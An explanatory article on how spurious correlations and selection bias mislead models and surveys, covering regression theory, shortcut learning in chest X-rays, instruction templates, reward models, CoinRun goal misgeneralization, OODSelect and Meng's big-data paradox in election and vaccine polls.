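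Counting the straight pieces in a decision boundary can measure a feature's simplicity when the feature is an artificial coordinate, but not when it is the background of a photograph. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) addressed the lack of a general definition of a feature and rigorously established simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer. More recent theory measures simplicity by how the data vary.

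### What sets the degree of reliance

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, derived a formula for how strongly a regression model relies on a spurious feature. They divide each input into an object a, such as a boat, and a background b, such as blue water. The label y depends only on the object, through true weights θ, plus some noise, but the background is correlated with the object. They measure reliance as

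C = Cov(f(ã, b), y)

where b and y come from the same image and ã is the object from an unrelated one. If pictures of trucks on boat backgrounds still tend to get boat-like outputs, C is positive.

The model minimises its mean squared error plus a penalty of λ times the squared norm of its weights, a common form of regularisation. Without the penalty, and with more examples than input dimensions, C is zero on average. The fitted weights then differ from the true ones only because of noise in the labels, which has nothing to do with the background. With the penalty, and with many examples and dimensions, C is close to

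θᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P_b Σ θ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, I is the identity matrix, P_b keeps only the background coordinates, and τ is an effective penalty that increases with λ.

The formula is easier to read with one number for the object and one for the background, each with variance 1, and a correlation of α between them. It then becomes

C = α²τ / ((1 + τ)² − α²)

If 90% of examples are aligned, α is 0.8. Reliance is zero without a penalty, rises to 0.11 at τ = 0.1, peaks at 0.20 at τ = 0.6, and falls to 0.05 by τ = 10. Dividing the weight between two correlated inputs incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one, so a moderate penalty increases reliance, while a very strong penalty shrinks every weight. The decline under strong penalties may be why Yang and colleagues found that the same kind of regularisation weakened their rare correlations.

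Reliance on the background also depends on two properties of the data. One is the strength of the correlation. With 70% of examples aligned, C at τ = 0.6 is only 0.04. The other is the simplicity of the background, which Bombari and Mondelli link to the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix. This eigenvalue is the variance along the direction in which backgrounds differ most. A plain blue background is simple in this sense because its pixels change together. In the small example, multiplying the background's variance by four raises C from 0.20 to 0.32. In 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of boats and trucks, reliance fell as Bombari and Mondelli spread the background's variance more evenly over its directions.

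They also proved, under some conditions on the data, that the λ with the lowest loss on new data from the training distribution lies where C is positive and still rising. A developer who tunes λ in the usual way, on held-out examples from the same source, will therefore get a model that uses the background.

Their two-layer neural networks relied on the spurious feature even when λ was close to zero, which the formula for plain regression does not predict. To explain this, they analysed a model that passes the input through a large number p of random non-linear units and trains only the final layer. When p is much larger than the number of examples n, its predictions approach those of plain regression with the penalty

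λ_eff = (2d / μ₁²) · (μ̃² / n + λ / p)

where d is the dimension of the object and of the background, and μ₁ and μ̃ measure the linear and non-linear parts of the units' response. An over-parameterised model therefore behaves as if it had a penalty even when λ is zero. In a simulation with d = 400 and n = 2,000, units with a common non-linear response had an effective penalty of about 0.05 and produced clear reliance. Nearly linear units had one of about 0.005 and produced almost none. This extends the account of model size to ordinary training, where Sagawa and colleagues had found poor results whatever the size. It belongs to the second regime, since the best predictor for the training distribution ignores the background.

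### Two tests of these explanations

If high variance makes a feature cheap to use, equalising the variance should reduce reliance. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, tried this on linear classifiers trained on the internal representations of existing networks. They showed that a maximum-margin classifier minimises

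Σ v_k² / λ_k

where v_k is its weight on the k-th principal direction of the data, rescaled to unit variance, and λ_k is the original variance in that direction. A direction with 100 times the variance of another costs a hundredth as much. Whitening, which rescales the data to have the same variance in every direction, removes this discount.

Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds and also improved it significantly on CelebA. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are the spurious feature. There too the whitened classifier relied on features that were less simple, but apparently no more stable. The results support the variance explanation for the two image datasets and show that a spurious feature isn't always the simple one.

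Whitening cannot help much in the first regime, because it leaves in place any information that the spurious feature carries and the stable one lacks. In a simulated problem with 90% of examples aligned and very little noise, the theorem of Holstege and colleagues gives the whitened classifier a weight of 0.97 on the stable feature and 0.02 on the spurious one, after allowing for scale. If the noise in both features is as large as the signal, the spurious feature does carry such information, and the same formula gives weights of 0.40 and 0.24.

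In the other test, reported in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The training sets included several altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2.5% or 10% of examples breaking the correlation. In most experiments, they trained every network until it had fitted all the training data. Networks with higher learning rates were more accurate on test images without the correlation, until the rate was so high that training broke down. Since networks that fitted the same data perfectly differed in how much they relied on the spurious feature, the data alone could not have determined that reliance.

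In the proposed mechanism, the network first learns the background and gets the misaligned examples wrong. Large steps quickly make its outputs more extreme, so it becomes confidently wrong on those examples. Suppose that 25 of 1,000 photographs are misaligned and the network follows the background with a score of 1. Under the standard loss for classifiers, the misaligned photographs contribute about 10% of the total loss. With a score of 5 they contribute 95%, so training mainly reduces their loss. In the experiments, the peak share of the loss from misaligned examples was strongly correlated with accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although Barsbey and colleagues call their account far from a complete explanation.

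### What more misaligned examples would change

All of these explanations predict less reliance in a balanced dataset, but they differ in what matters on the way there.

| Explanation | Regime | Prediction as misaligned examples become more numerous |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy stable feature | First | Only their share matters. The shape rule becomes the better one once the background is wrong more often than the shape |
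| Geometric skew | Second | Reliance falls as they become as hard to fit by the stable feature as the whole dataset |
| Statistical skew | Second | Reliance falls with ln(p/(1 − p)) and reaches zero when half are misaligned |
| Memorised minorities | First, with the optimum restored by extra weight and then missed | The shortcut saves less norm, because the model has more exceptions to memorise |
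| Simplicity bias | Second | No exact threshold. Networks ignored better features when the simple one was wrong for 5% of examples |
| Regularised regression | Second | Reliance falls as the correlation α weakens |

Duplicating the existing cows on sand would reduce the statistical skew but leave the geometric skew unchanged, because the maximum-margin classifier would stay the same. In the example with shape scores, adding one cow on sand with a score of 0.5 and its mirror-image camel would lower the background weight from 0.6 to zero. Adding another thousand cows on sand with scores above 2 instead would leave the weight at 0.6.

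## Documented failures, and why ordinary tests missed them

Researchers studying why networks adopt spurious features mostly skew their data on purpose, but routine decisions about which hospitals, cameras or sentence templates to use have produced equally strong skews.

### Where the picture was taken

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They collected 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained the models on the NIH images, the Mount Sinai images or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

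The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Zech and colleagues gave two likely reasons. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports also counted an image as positive even if the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

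They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | On Mount Sinai | On both pooled | On Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
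| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when each hospital's images were tested separately. The pooled score was higher because it included comparisons between hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images and NIH 80% of the others, so a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUC of 0.861. That rule is useless in Indiana, where the model's AUC fell to 0.815. This was still the best of the three Indiana scores, so pooling made the internal score misleading without making the model worse there.

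To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues drew five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new images from the same cohort | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
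| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This selects on hospital and diagnosis together, and in the first row it produces an odds ratio of about 110 between being at Mount Sinai and having pneumonia. As the skew increased, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so some of the variation in the last column may be due to chance. But the gap between internal and Indiana scores was statistically significant in all four skewed cohorts and nearly zero in the balanced one.

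A network can base its predictions on the hospital only if it can tell which hospital an image came from. A separate network trained to do this identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have hidden the source, because in a sample of NIH images, 36 of an image's 49 regions, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

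Training on data from a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without an error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% of portable X-rays, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department). Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in scanners only when they looked through the images afterwards.

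*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained to be insensitive to one such cue, the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Radiographers usually take X-rays from front to back when a patient is too ill to stand, so the direction correlates with how ill the patient is. The classifier performed better at outside hospitals than an ordinary one, which suggests that the ordinary classifier had been using the direction.

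The data for detecting COVID-19 was even more skewed. Developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. In such data, a rule that ranks images only by their source separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, called this "a nearly ideal scenario" for learning shortcuts. They analyzed what the outputs of recent detectors depended on and found that the detectors relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The detectors appeared accurate but failed at new hospitals.

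*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to look for such cues in the data before training a diagnostic model. Its "detectives" are classifiers that each detect one image property, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate infected from uninfected patients, its property is a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast both predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early open collection released by computer scientists. Neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals, though these tests can't rule out other shortcuts.

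In wildlife camera data, species labels also correlate with location. A fixed camera takes thousands of pictures with nearly the same background, and some species pass one camera much more often than another. Beery and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures from some camera locations and tested them on new pictures from the same locations and from others. About 19% of the classifications were wrong at familiar locations and about 41% at new ones. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to about 8% and 20%. The background therefore explains part of the errors, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Cropping does not remove differences between cameras in angle, lighting and distance.

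### How the text was written

In language data, the spurious feature can be the form of a sentence. Developers fine-tune language models on instruction data, which pairs requests with good answers. To produce enough of it, they often insert the contents of existing datasets into a fixed set of templates for each task, so the template predicts the subject of the request.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* using syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, proper noun. They took facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works, and gave each subject area its own template. The wording stated only that one thing was associated with another, so it gave no hint of the subject area. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples.

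The models had to complete each fact in its subject's own sentence template, in another subject's template, in the original template with key words replaced by antonyms, and in the original template with random words of the right parts of speech. For example, a fact about a country might appear in the template for musical genres. The table gives the share of correct completions for the versions of the models already trained to follow instructions.

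| Parameters | Own template | Another subject's template | Own template, antonyms | Own template, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

Changing the template reduced the models' correct answers by about half, although the facts were the same, while reversing the meaning of key words barely reduced them. Using a larger model did not prevent this failure. The low scores with random words show that the pattern alone was not enough, at least in this experiment. For sentences reworded in a new structure, accuracy in the original subject area rose with model size from 0.53 to 0.84, but the largest model scored only 0.50 when the paraphrase came from another subject's template.

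Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in models they had not fine-tuned, using tasks from FlanV2, a widely used instruction dataset built from templates. In prompts that asked models to judge the sentiment of tweets, they replaced words with synonyms. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had an accuracy of 0.85 on "in-domain" prompts and 0.48 on "cross-domain" ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.36, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

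These figures are weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment. Shaib and colleagues couldn't see which templates accompanied which examples in training, so they counted a template as in-domain if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording. This selects on the outcome, because a model that is right with one wording is more likely to be right with a near-copy of it, even if it has learned no link between syntax and subject. They also call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they could not confirm that those models were trained on FlanV2. They did not test any reasoning models.

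A related failure affects reward models, which score another model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. If the question is about an image, judging the answers should require looking at it. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three collections of such pairs and tested each model on all three. On average, the models picked the preferred answer in 91.4% of test pairs from the collection they were trained on, but in only 68.1% of test pairs from the other collections.

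Li and colleagues removed the images to find out what the models had learned. The figures below show accuracy on new pairs from the training collection.

| | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in training and testing | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No images at any stage | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Images in training only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Text alone was thus nearly enough. In POVID, this is because the rejected answers are standard answers with false statements about the image inserted, and these statements often add descriptive details irrelevant to the question. A model can learn to reject answers with such details without checking the image. The model trained on POVID was right about every pair in POVID's own test set, but about only 47.8% of pairs in one of the other collections, slightly worse than guessing.

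Answer length was another cue, but its direction differed between datasets. The preferred answer was longer in 67.8% of the RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of the POVID pairs. Balancing the lengths in the test sets reduced the accuracy of text-only models only slightly, so they must also have relied on subtler cues.

Li and colleagues then used text-only models to divide each outside test set into pairs those models judged correctly and pairs they judged incorrectly. Ordinary reward models, which had access to the images, were on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate on the second group. Part of that gap would probably appear anyway, because pairs that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another that started from the same weights. But the accuracy of a model that mainly judged the images would not have depended so heavily on whether a text-only model was right.

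### A coin that was always in the same place

The same thing can happen to an agent that learns by trial and error. In the video game CoinRun, the player runs through a level full of obstacles and earns a reward by reaching a coin. The standard version generates a new layout for each level but always places the coin at the right end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on these levels and then moved the coin elsewhere. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

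During training, "go to the coin" and "go to the end" earned exactly the same reward because every level had the coin at the end. Unlike the medical models, the agent remained competent on unfamiliar levels, where it navigated skillfully to the wrong place.

Langosco and colleagues also placed the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels. Even a few percent of such levels made the agents much less likely to run past the coin, and the failure became rarer as the share increased. These levels were unusually informative because an agent that ran to the end without getting the coin received no reward.

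### What a held-out test measures

Developers in all these fields test their models on examples held out from training. They usually shuffle the data, train on one part, use another to adjust settings, and measure accuracy on the rest. This catches overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. But all the parts come from the same collection, so the held-out score estimates only R_train and does not measure how much R_deploy differs from it.

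A held-out test can therefore favour the worse model. Of the models that Zech and colleagues trained on their engineered cohorts, the one trained on the most skewed cohort had the highest internal score, 0.899, while the one trained on the balanced cohort scored 0.739. A hospital in Indiana choosing by internal score alone would pick the first, but on its own patients the first scored 0.641 and the second 0.732. Similarly, the usual test for a CoinRun agent uses newly generated levels, which have new obstacles but the same coin position, so an agent that ignores the coin still passes.

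Won and colleagues (2025) built *SpurBreast*, a dataset of breast scans, to study spurious correlations. In one version, every scan with a tumour comes from a white patient and every scan without one comes from an Asian patient. A model can then do well in training and validation by detecting ethnicity instead of tumours, and only a test set without this correlation would reveal the problem.

Testing on data from elsewhere exposed most of these failures, but it can still miss a spurious feature. DeGrave and colleagues warn that a shortcut may also work at the outside hospital, so a good score there does not mean that the model detects disease.

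Good results on some cases in an outside test set can also hide bad results on others. Grunenwald and colleagues trained a text classifier in the ordinary way on data where an actor cue was correlated with the label. Its accuracy was 75.9% on clean text, 87.0% where the cue agreed with the label, and 57.4% where it contradicted the label. The average of the three is 73.4%, only slightly below the clean figure, because the gain where the cue agreed offset more than half of the loss where it didn't.

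### Accuracy on the line

The effect of averaging matters for a larger dispute about how common harmful spurious correlations are. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared the accuracy of many models on their training distribution and on a different one, using more than 3,000 trained models in all. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. The two accuracies usually fell close to a straight line:

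Φ⁻¹(accuracy out of distribution) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy in distribution) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The constants a and b depend on the pair of datasets. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected set of similar photographs, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. For 162 models that classified satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%.

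Models on the line usually had different accuracy on the two distributions. They could lose a lot of accuracy on the new one and still keep nearly the same ranking. Training on a larger random sample of the same data moved a model along the line but not off it. Miller and colleagues concluded that where the line holds, improving accuracy in distribution reliably improves it out of distribution.

They also reported exceptions. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the line explained 88.1% of the variation among networks first trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, but only 53.6% among networks trained from scratch. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one.

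Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that people have often taken the pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in practice. The reasoning is that if models differed mainly in how much they relied on spurious features, those with the highest in-distribution scores would have the lowest out-of-distribution scores, and the line would slope downwards.

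But models also differ in general ability, and a pooled score combines both differences. For example, two models might be trained on cow and camel pictures of which 90% are aligned, and then tested on pictures from a new farm where 80% are.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on aligned pictures | 85% | 95% |
| Accuracy on misaligned pictures | 75% | 60% |
| Training distribution (90% aligned) | 84% | 91.5% |
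| New farm (80% aligned) | 83% | 88% |

Model B is more accurate in both places, so the two models fit an upward line. But it is 15 points worse on misaligned pictures, and it would do worse overall anywhere that fewer than 60% of pictures are aligned. So models can fit an upward line across pooled data even when they rely heavily on the background. Worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the group where the model does worst, reveals the problem if someone has recorded which pictures are misaligned, but most benchmarks have no such records.

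### Subsets where the trend reverses

Salaudeen and colleagues developed OODSelect to look for such groups without records. For each benchmark, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models of many designs on the same data and recorded whether each model classified each out-of-distribution example correctly. OODSelect then searches for a subset of these examples, of a given size, on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower accuracy.

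To do this, it gives each example a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, and calculates each model's accuracy on the weighted examples. It then adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

corr(accuracy in distribution, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(k − Σ sⱼ)²

The correlation is calculated across models, after the same Φ⁻¹ transformation, and the second term keeps the subset's size close to k. Trying every subset would be impossible with up to 146,722 examples. Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the search for many values of k and, by convention, counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal.

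For each benchmark, the table shows the largest subset that met this standard. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how closely the accuracies follow a straight line, while the rank correlation uses only the order of the models.

| Benchmark and outside data | Share of outside examples | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
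| Toxic comments, other groups mentioned | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, new camera | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Terra Incognita uses pictures from four of the wildlife cameras in Beery and colleagues' work. Models train on pictures from three cameras and are tested on pictures from the fourth. In one example, the search kept bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, and left out bobcats in the centre of a daylight picture, which resembled the training data. In the chest X-rays, the subset contained a higher share of patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The models that were most accurate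 overall did worse on those patients.

### Could the search create the reversal by itself?

The weights sⱼ are a selection rule that depends on the models' answers. Selection can create a correlation between unrelated things, as it did in Berkson's hospital, and it might have done so here. If some answers are right or wrong by luck, a large test set will contain examples that the weaker models happened to get right and the stronger ones wrong, and the search would select those examples.

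Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by splitting the models into three groups. They used 60% to choose the examples, 20% to tune the search, and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlations. Lucky answers by one group of weak models would not recur in another. Because networks of similar design may make similar mistakes, the researchers also chose subsets using some families of networks and tested those subsets on others. This changed the strength of the correlation, but the reversal remained. Random subsets almost always kept a positive correlation. Luck alone is therefore a poor explanation for the larger reversals.

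Wrong labels are a more serious alternative explanation, because they affect all models alike. Suppose two models correctly identify 80% and 95% of images in a two-class task. On images with the wrong label, every correct identification counts as a mistake, so the models score 20% and 5%. The better model scores lower, and any other good model would also score badly, whether or not it was used to choose the subset. Chest X-rays are an obvious concern, since software extracted many of their labels from written reports.

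As a check, Salaudeen and colleagues looked at the examples that models most often got wrong and found correlations mostly near zero. They took this as a sign that the method does not confuse spurious correlations with general difficulty or label noise. The check is weak for small sets, because if every model gets every example wrong, there are no differences in accuracy to correlate. Among the 7,500 hardest X-rays, the correlation was −0.44, which many wrong labels could produce.

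Better evidence comes from their tests of vision-language models, which they did not train on the benchmarks. These models can classify an image from a written description of each category. Models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also tended to have higher accuracy on the selected subsets, with correlations of at least 0.62. Wrong labels should have reversed this trend too, so the reversal seems to depend on what the other models learned from the training data, as it would if a spurious feature caused it. This argument is stronger for everyday photographs than for X-rays and tissue slides, where a general-purpose model may do little better than guess.

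The subset sizes need more caution. The search can freely add examples that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, because they change all the accuracies equally and so have almost no effect on the correlation. A subset of 10,000 might consist of 1,000 examples with a true reversal and 9,000 that every model classifies correctly. The 77% figure for chest X-rays is therefore the size of the largest subset the search could assemble, and the share of patients harmed by a spurious feature could be much smaller.

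Two of the reversals also depend on which correlation is used. For hospital 5 in Camelyon17 and the sketches in PACS, the Pearson correlation is negative but the rank correlation is positive, so a few models with extreme scores probably account for the negative value. The reversals for X-rays, comments, VLCS and Terra Incognita hold on both measures.

Running the same search on held-out examples from the training sources would help to settle the cause, but Salaudeen and colleagues do not report this comparison. Some reversal would be unsurprising there, since those sources contain misaligned examples too. But if the reversed subsets were just as large, the change of hospital or camera could not have produced them. In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of pooling different kinds of example. In the version published at NeurIPS,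 a machine learning conference, they write "can be" instead, and their evidence supports that more cautious wording.

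## Why a larger sample of the same kind keeps the error

Any number computed from a dataset, such as an average, a correlation or a model's error rate, can contain both sampling error, which comes from chance, and selection error, which comes from the rule for choosing examples. Collecting more examples by the same rule reduces the sampling error but not the selection error.

In the cow and camel example, keeping nine aligned photographs for every misaligned one raises the correlation between animal and background from 0 to 0.8. Chance moves the measured correlation by about 1/√n in a random sample and 0.6/√n in the selected one, which gives these ranges for 95% of samples:

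| Photographs | Random sample | Selected sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| 10,000 | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.79 to 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.002 to 0.002 | 0.799 to 0.801 |

Both columns settle down at the same speed, but the second settles on a correlation that the population doesn't have.

*What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) uses this idea to reinterpret an earlier result by Liu and He, who trained networks to tell which collection a photograph came from. Accuracy rose with the number of training photographs, which they took as evidence that the networks were learning general patterns of meaning. The 2026 paper argues that the collections differ in image resolution, and that more photographs simply give a network a more accurate estimate of each collection's distribution of resolutions. In one collection, a sample of 20 photographs already had roughly the right distribution,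 and a sample of 2,000 matched it almost perfectly. This match shows that resolution was available as a cue, but does not by itself show that the networks relied on it.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average. Take a population of N people, and let G be the value of interest, for example 1 for someone who plans to vote for a certain candidate and 0 for anyone else. As before, S is 1 for people who enter the data and 0 for the rest. If n people enter, the sampled fraction is f = n/N (no relation to the model f). Writing avg for an average over the whole population, the sample mean is

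avg(S·G) / avg(S) = avg(S·G) / f

Subtracting the population mean, avg(G), leaves

sample mean − population mean = [avg(S·G) − f · avg(G)] / f = Cov(S, G) / f

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Because S is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). With ρ for the correlation between S and G, and σ for the standard deviation of G, the error becomes

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

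Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is positive if people with high values are more likely to enter the data and negative if they are less likely. The second factor depends on the quantity of data, and the third depends on how much people's values differ. The formula holds however the sample was collected, as long as the recorded values are correct.

The second factor depends on the fraction of the population sampled, not the number of people. Even a sample of a million, in a country of 250 million adults, makes √((1 − f)/f) about 16. Random sampling works because it keeps ρ small enough to cancel this factor. The average of ρ² in a simple random sample is 1/(N − 1), and *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review, gives 1/√N as the typical size of ρ for probability samples in general. For the 231.6 million people eligible to vote in the United States in 2016,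 1/√N is less than 0.0001. When people decide for themselves whether to respond, nothing keeps ρ that close to zero.

Meng also converts a biased sample into an effective sample size, the number of random responses that would have the same mean squared error. A random sample of n_eff people has a mean squared error of about σ²/n_eff. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives

n_eff ≈ f / ((1 − f) · ρ²)

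Survey statisticians have long used another effective sample size, due to Kish, which accounts only for precision lost through unequal weights. If the weights are equal, it is the same as the actual sample size, even when the sample is badly biased.

### Two elections

Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it has S = 1. But after an election, the population mean is public. Meng compared the answers of respondents to the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of 64,600 people, who had actually voted with the result in each state. The values of ρ centred on zero for Hillary Clinton's share of the vote, but were negative in almost every state for Donald Trump's, averaging about −0.005.

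To see what such a correlation does to a very large sample, Meng imagined pooling all the polls of the campaign. By a rough guess they had reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With f = 0.01, ρ = −0.005 and an evenly divided electorate, for which σ is 0.5, the error is

−0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

The pooled poll would put Trump at 47.5% instead of 50%. Its effective sample size is 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.005²), or about 400. The loss occurs because 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond, compared with 1.05% of everyone else, a difference that is hard to notice. The calculation assumes that every poll shares the same ρ. Real polls differ in how they recruit people, so some of their errors could cancel.

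By the usual formula, 2.3 million responses have a margin of error below 0.1 percentage points, while 400 random responses have one of about 5 points. The large sample is no more biased than a small one collected in the same way, but the interval around its estimate is much narrower. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With a bias of 2.5 points, the conventional 95% interval from 400 responses still contains the true value about 84% of the time. That falls to 50% with 1,600 responses and about 0.1% with 10,000.

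*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the analysis for the 2024 election with a later edition of the same survey. The organisers had matched 60,000 respondents to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race. Among confirmed voters, ρ for Trump's share still averaged −0.0030, so matching had not removed the problem. Chooi also calculated each state's effective sample size, and found that the 85 responses from Vermont were worth 12 random ones and the 4,222 from Texas were worth 19. The survey had reached a similar fraction of voters in both states, so a sample 50 times larger was worth only 7 more random responses. These sizes include respondents who were undecided or did not vote, so some of the error has causes other than who chose to answer.

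Information from outside the sample did help. Chooi used the average ρ from 2016 to predict the error in each state in 2024, then subtracted the predicted error. This reduced the typical error in Trump's share from 13 percentage points to 5. The method depends on ρ staying about the same from one election to the next, as it happened to do here.

### The vaccine surveys

Vaccination records provide another population mean to check surveys against. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three online surveys with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

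| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

The CDC's count was imperfect, but a 5% error in it would move these figures by only about 3 points either way. The Axios-Ipsos poll's 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and had a negligible chance of containing the CDC figure. In April 2021, the survey's 250,000 weekly responses had an effective sample size of less than 10.

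Delphi-Facebook invited active Facebook users, while Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. Delphi-Facebook's weights corrected for age and gender but not education, and people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, remained under-represented by almost 20 points. The lack of an education correction can't fully explain the error, because Household Pulse corrected for education and race and still overestimated uptake by more than ten points.

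The Axios-Ipsos poll's small size does not explain its accuracy, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined missed the CDC figure. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) found a similar case in India, where the Facebook survey had 25,000 responses a week and typically overestimated vaccination by 38.5 points. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people was still off by 16 points, which gave it an effective sample size of 9.

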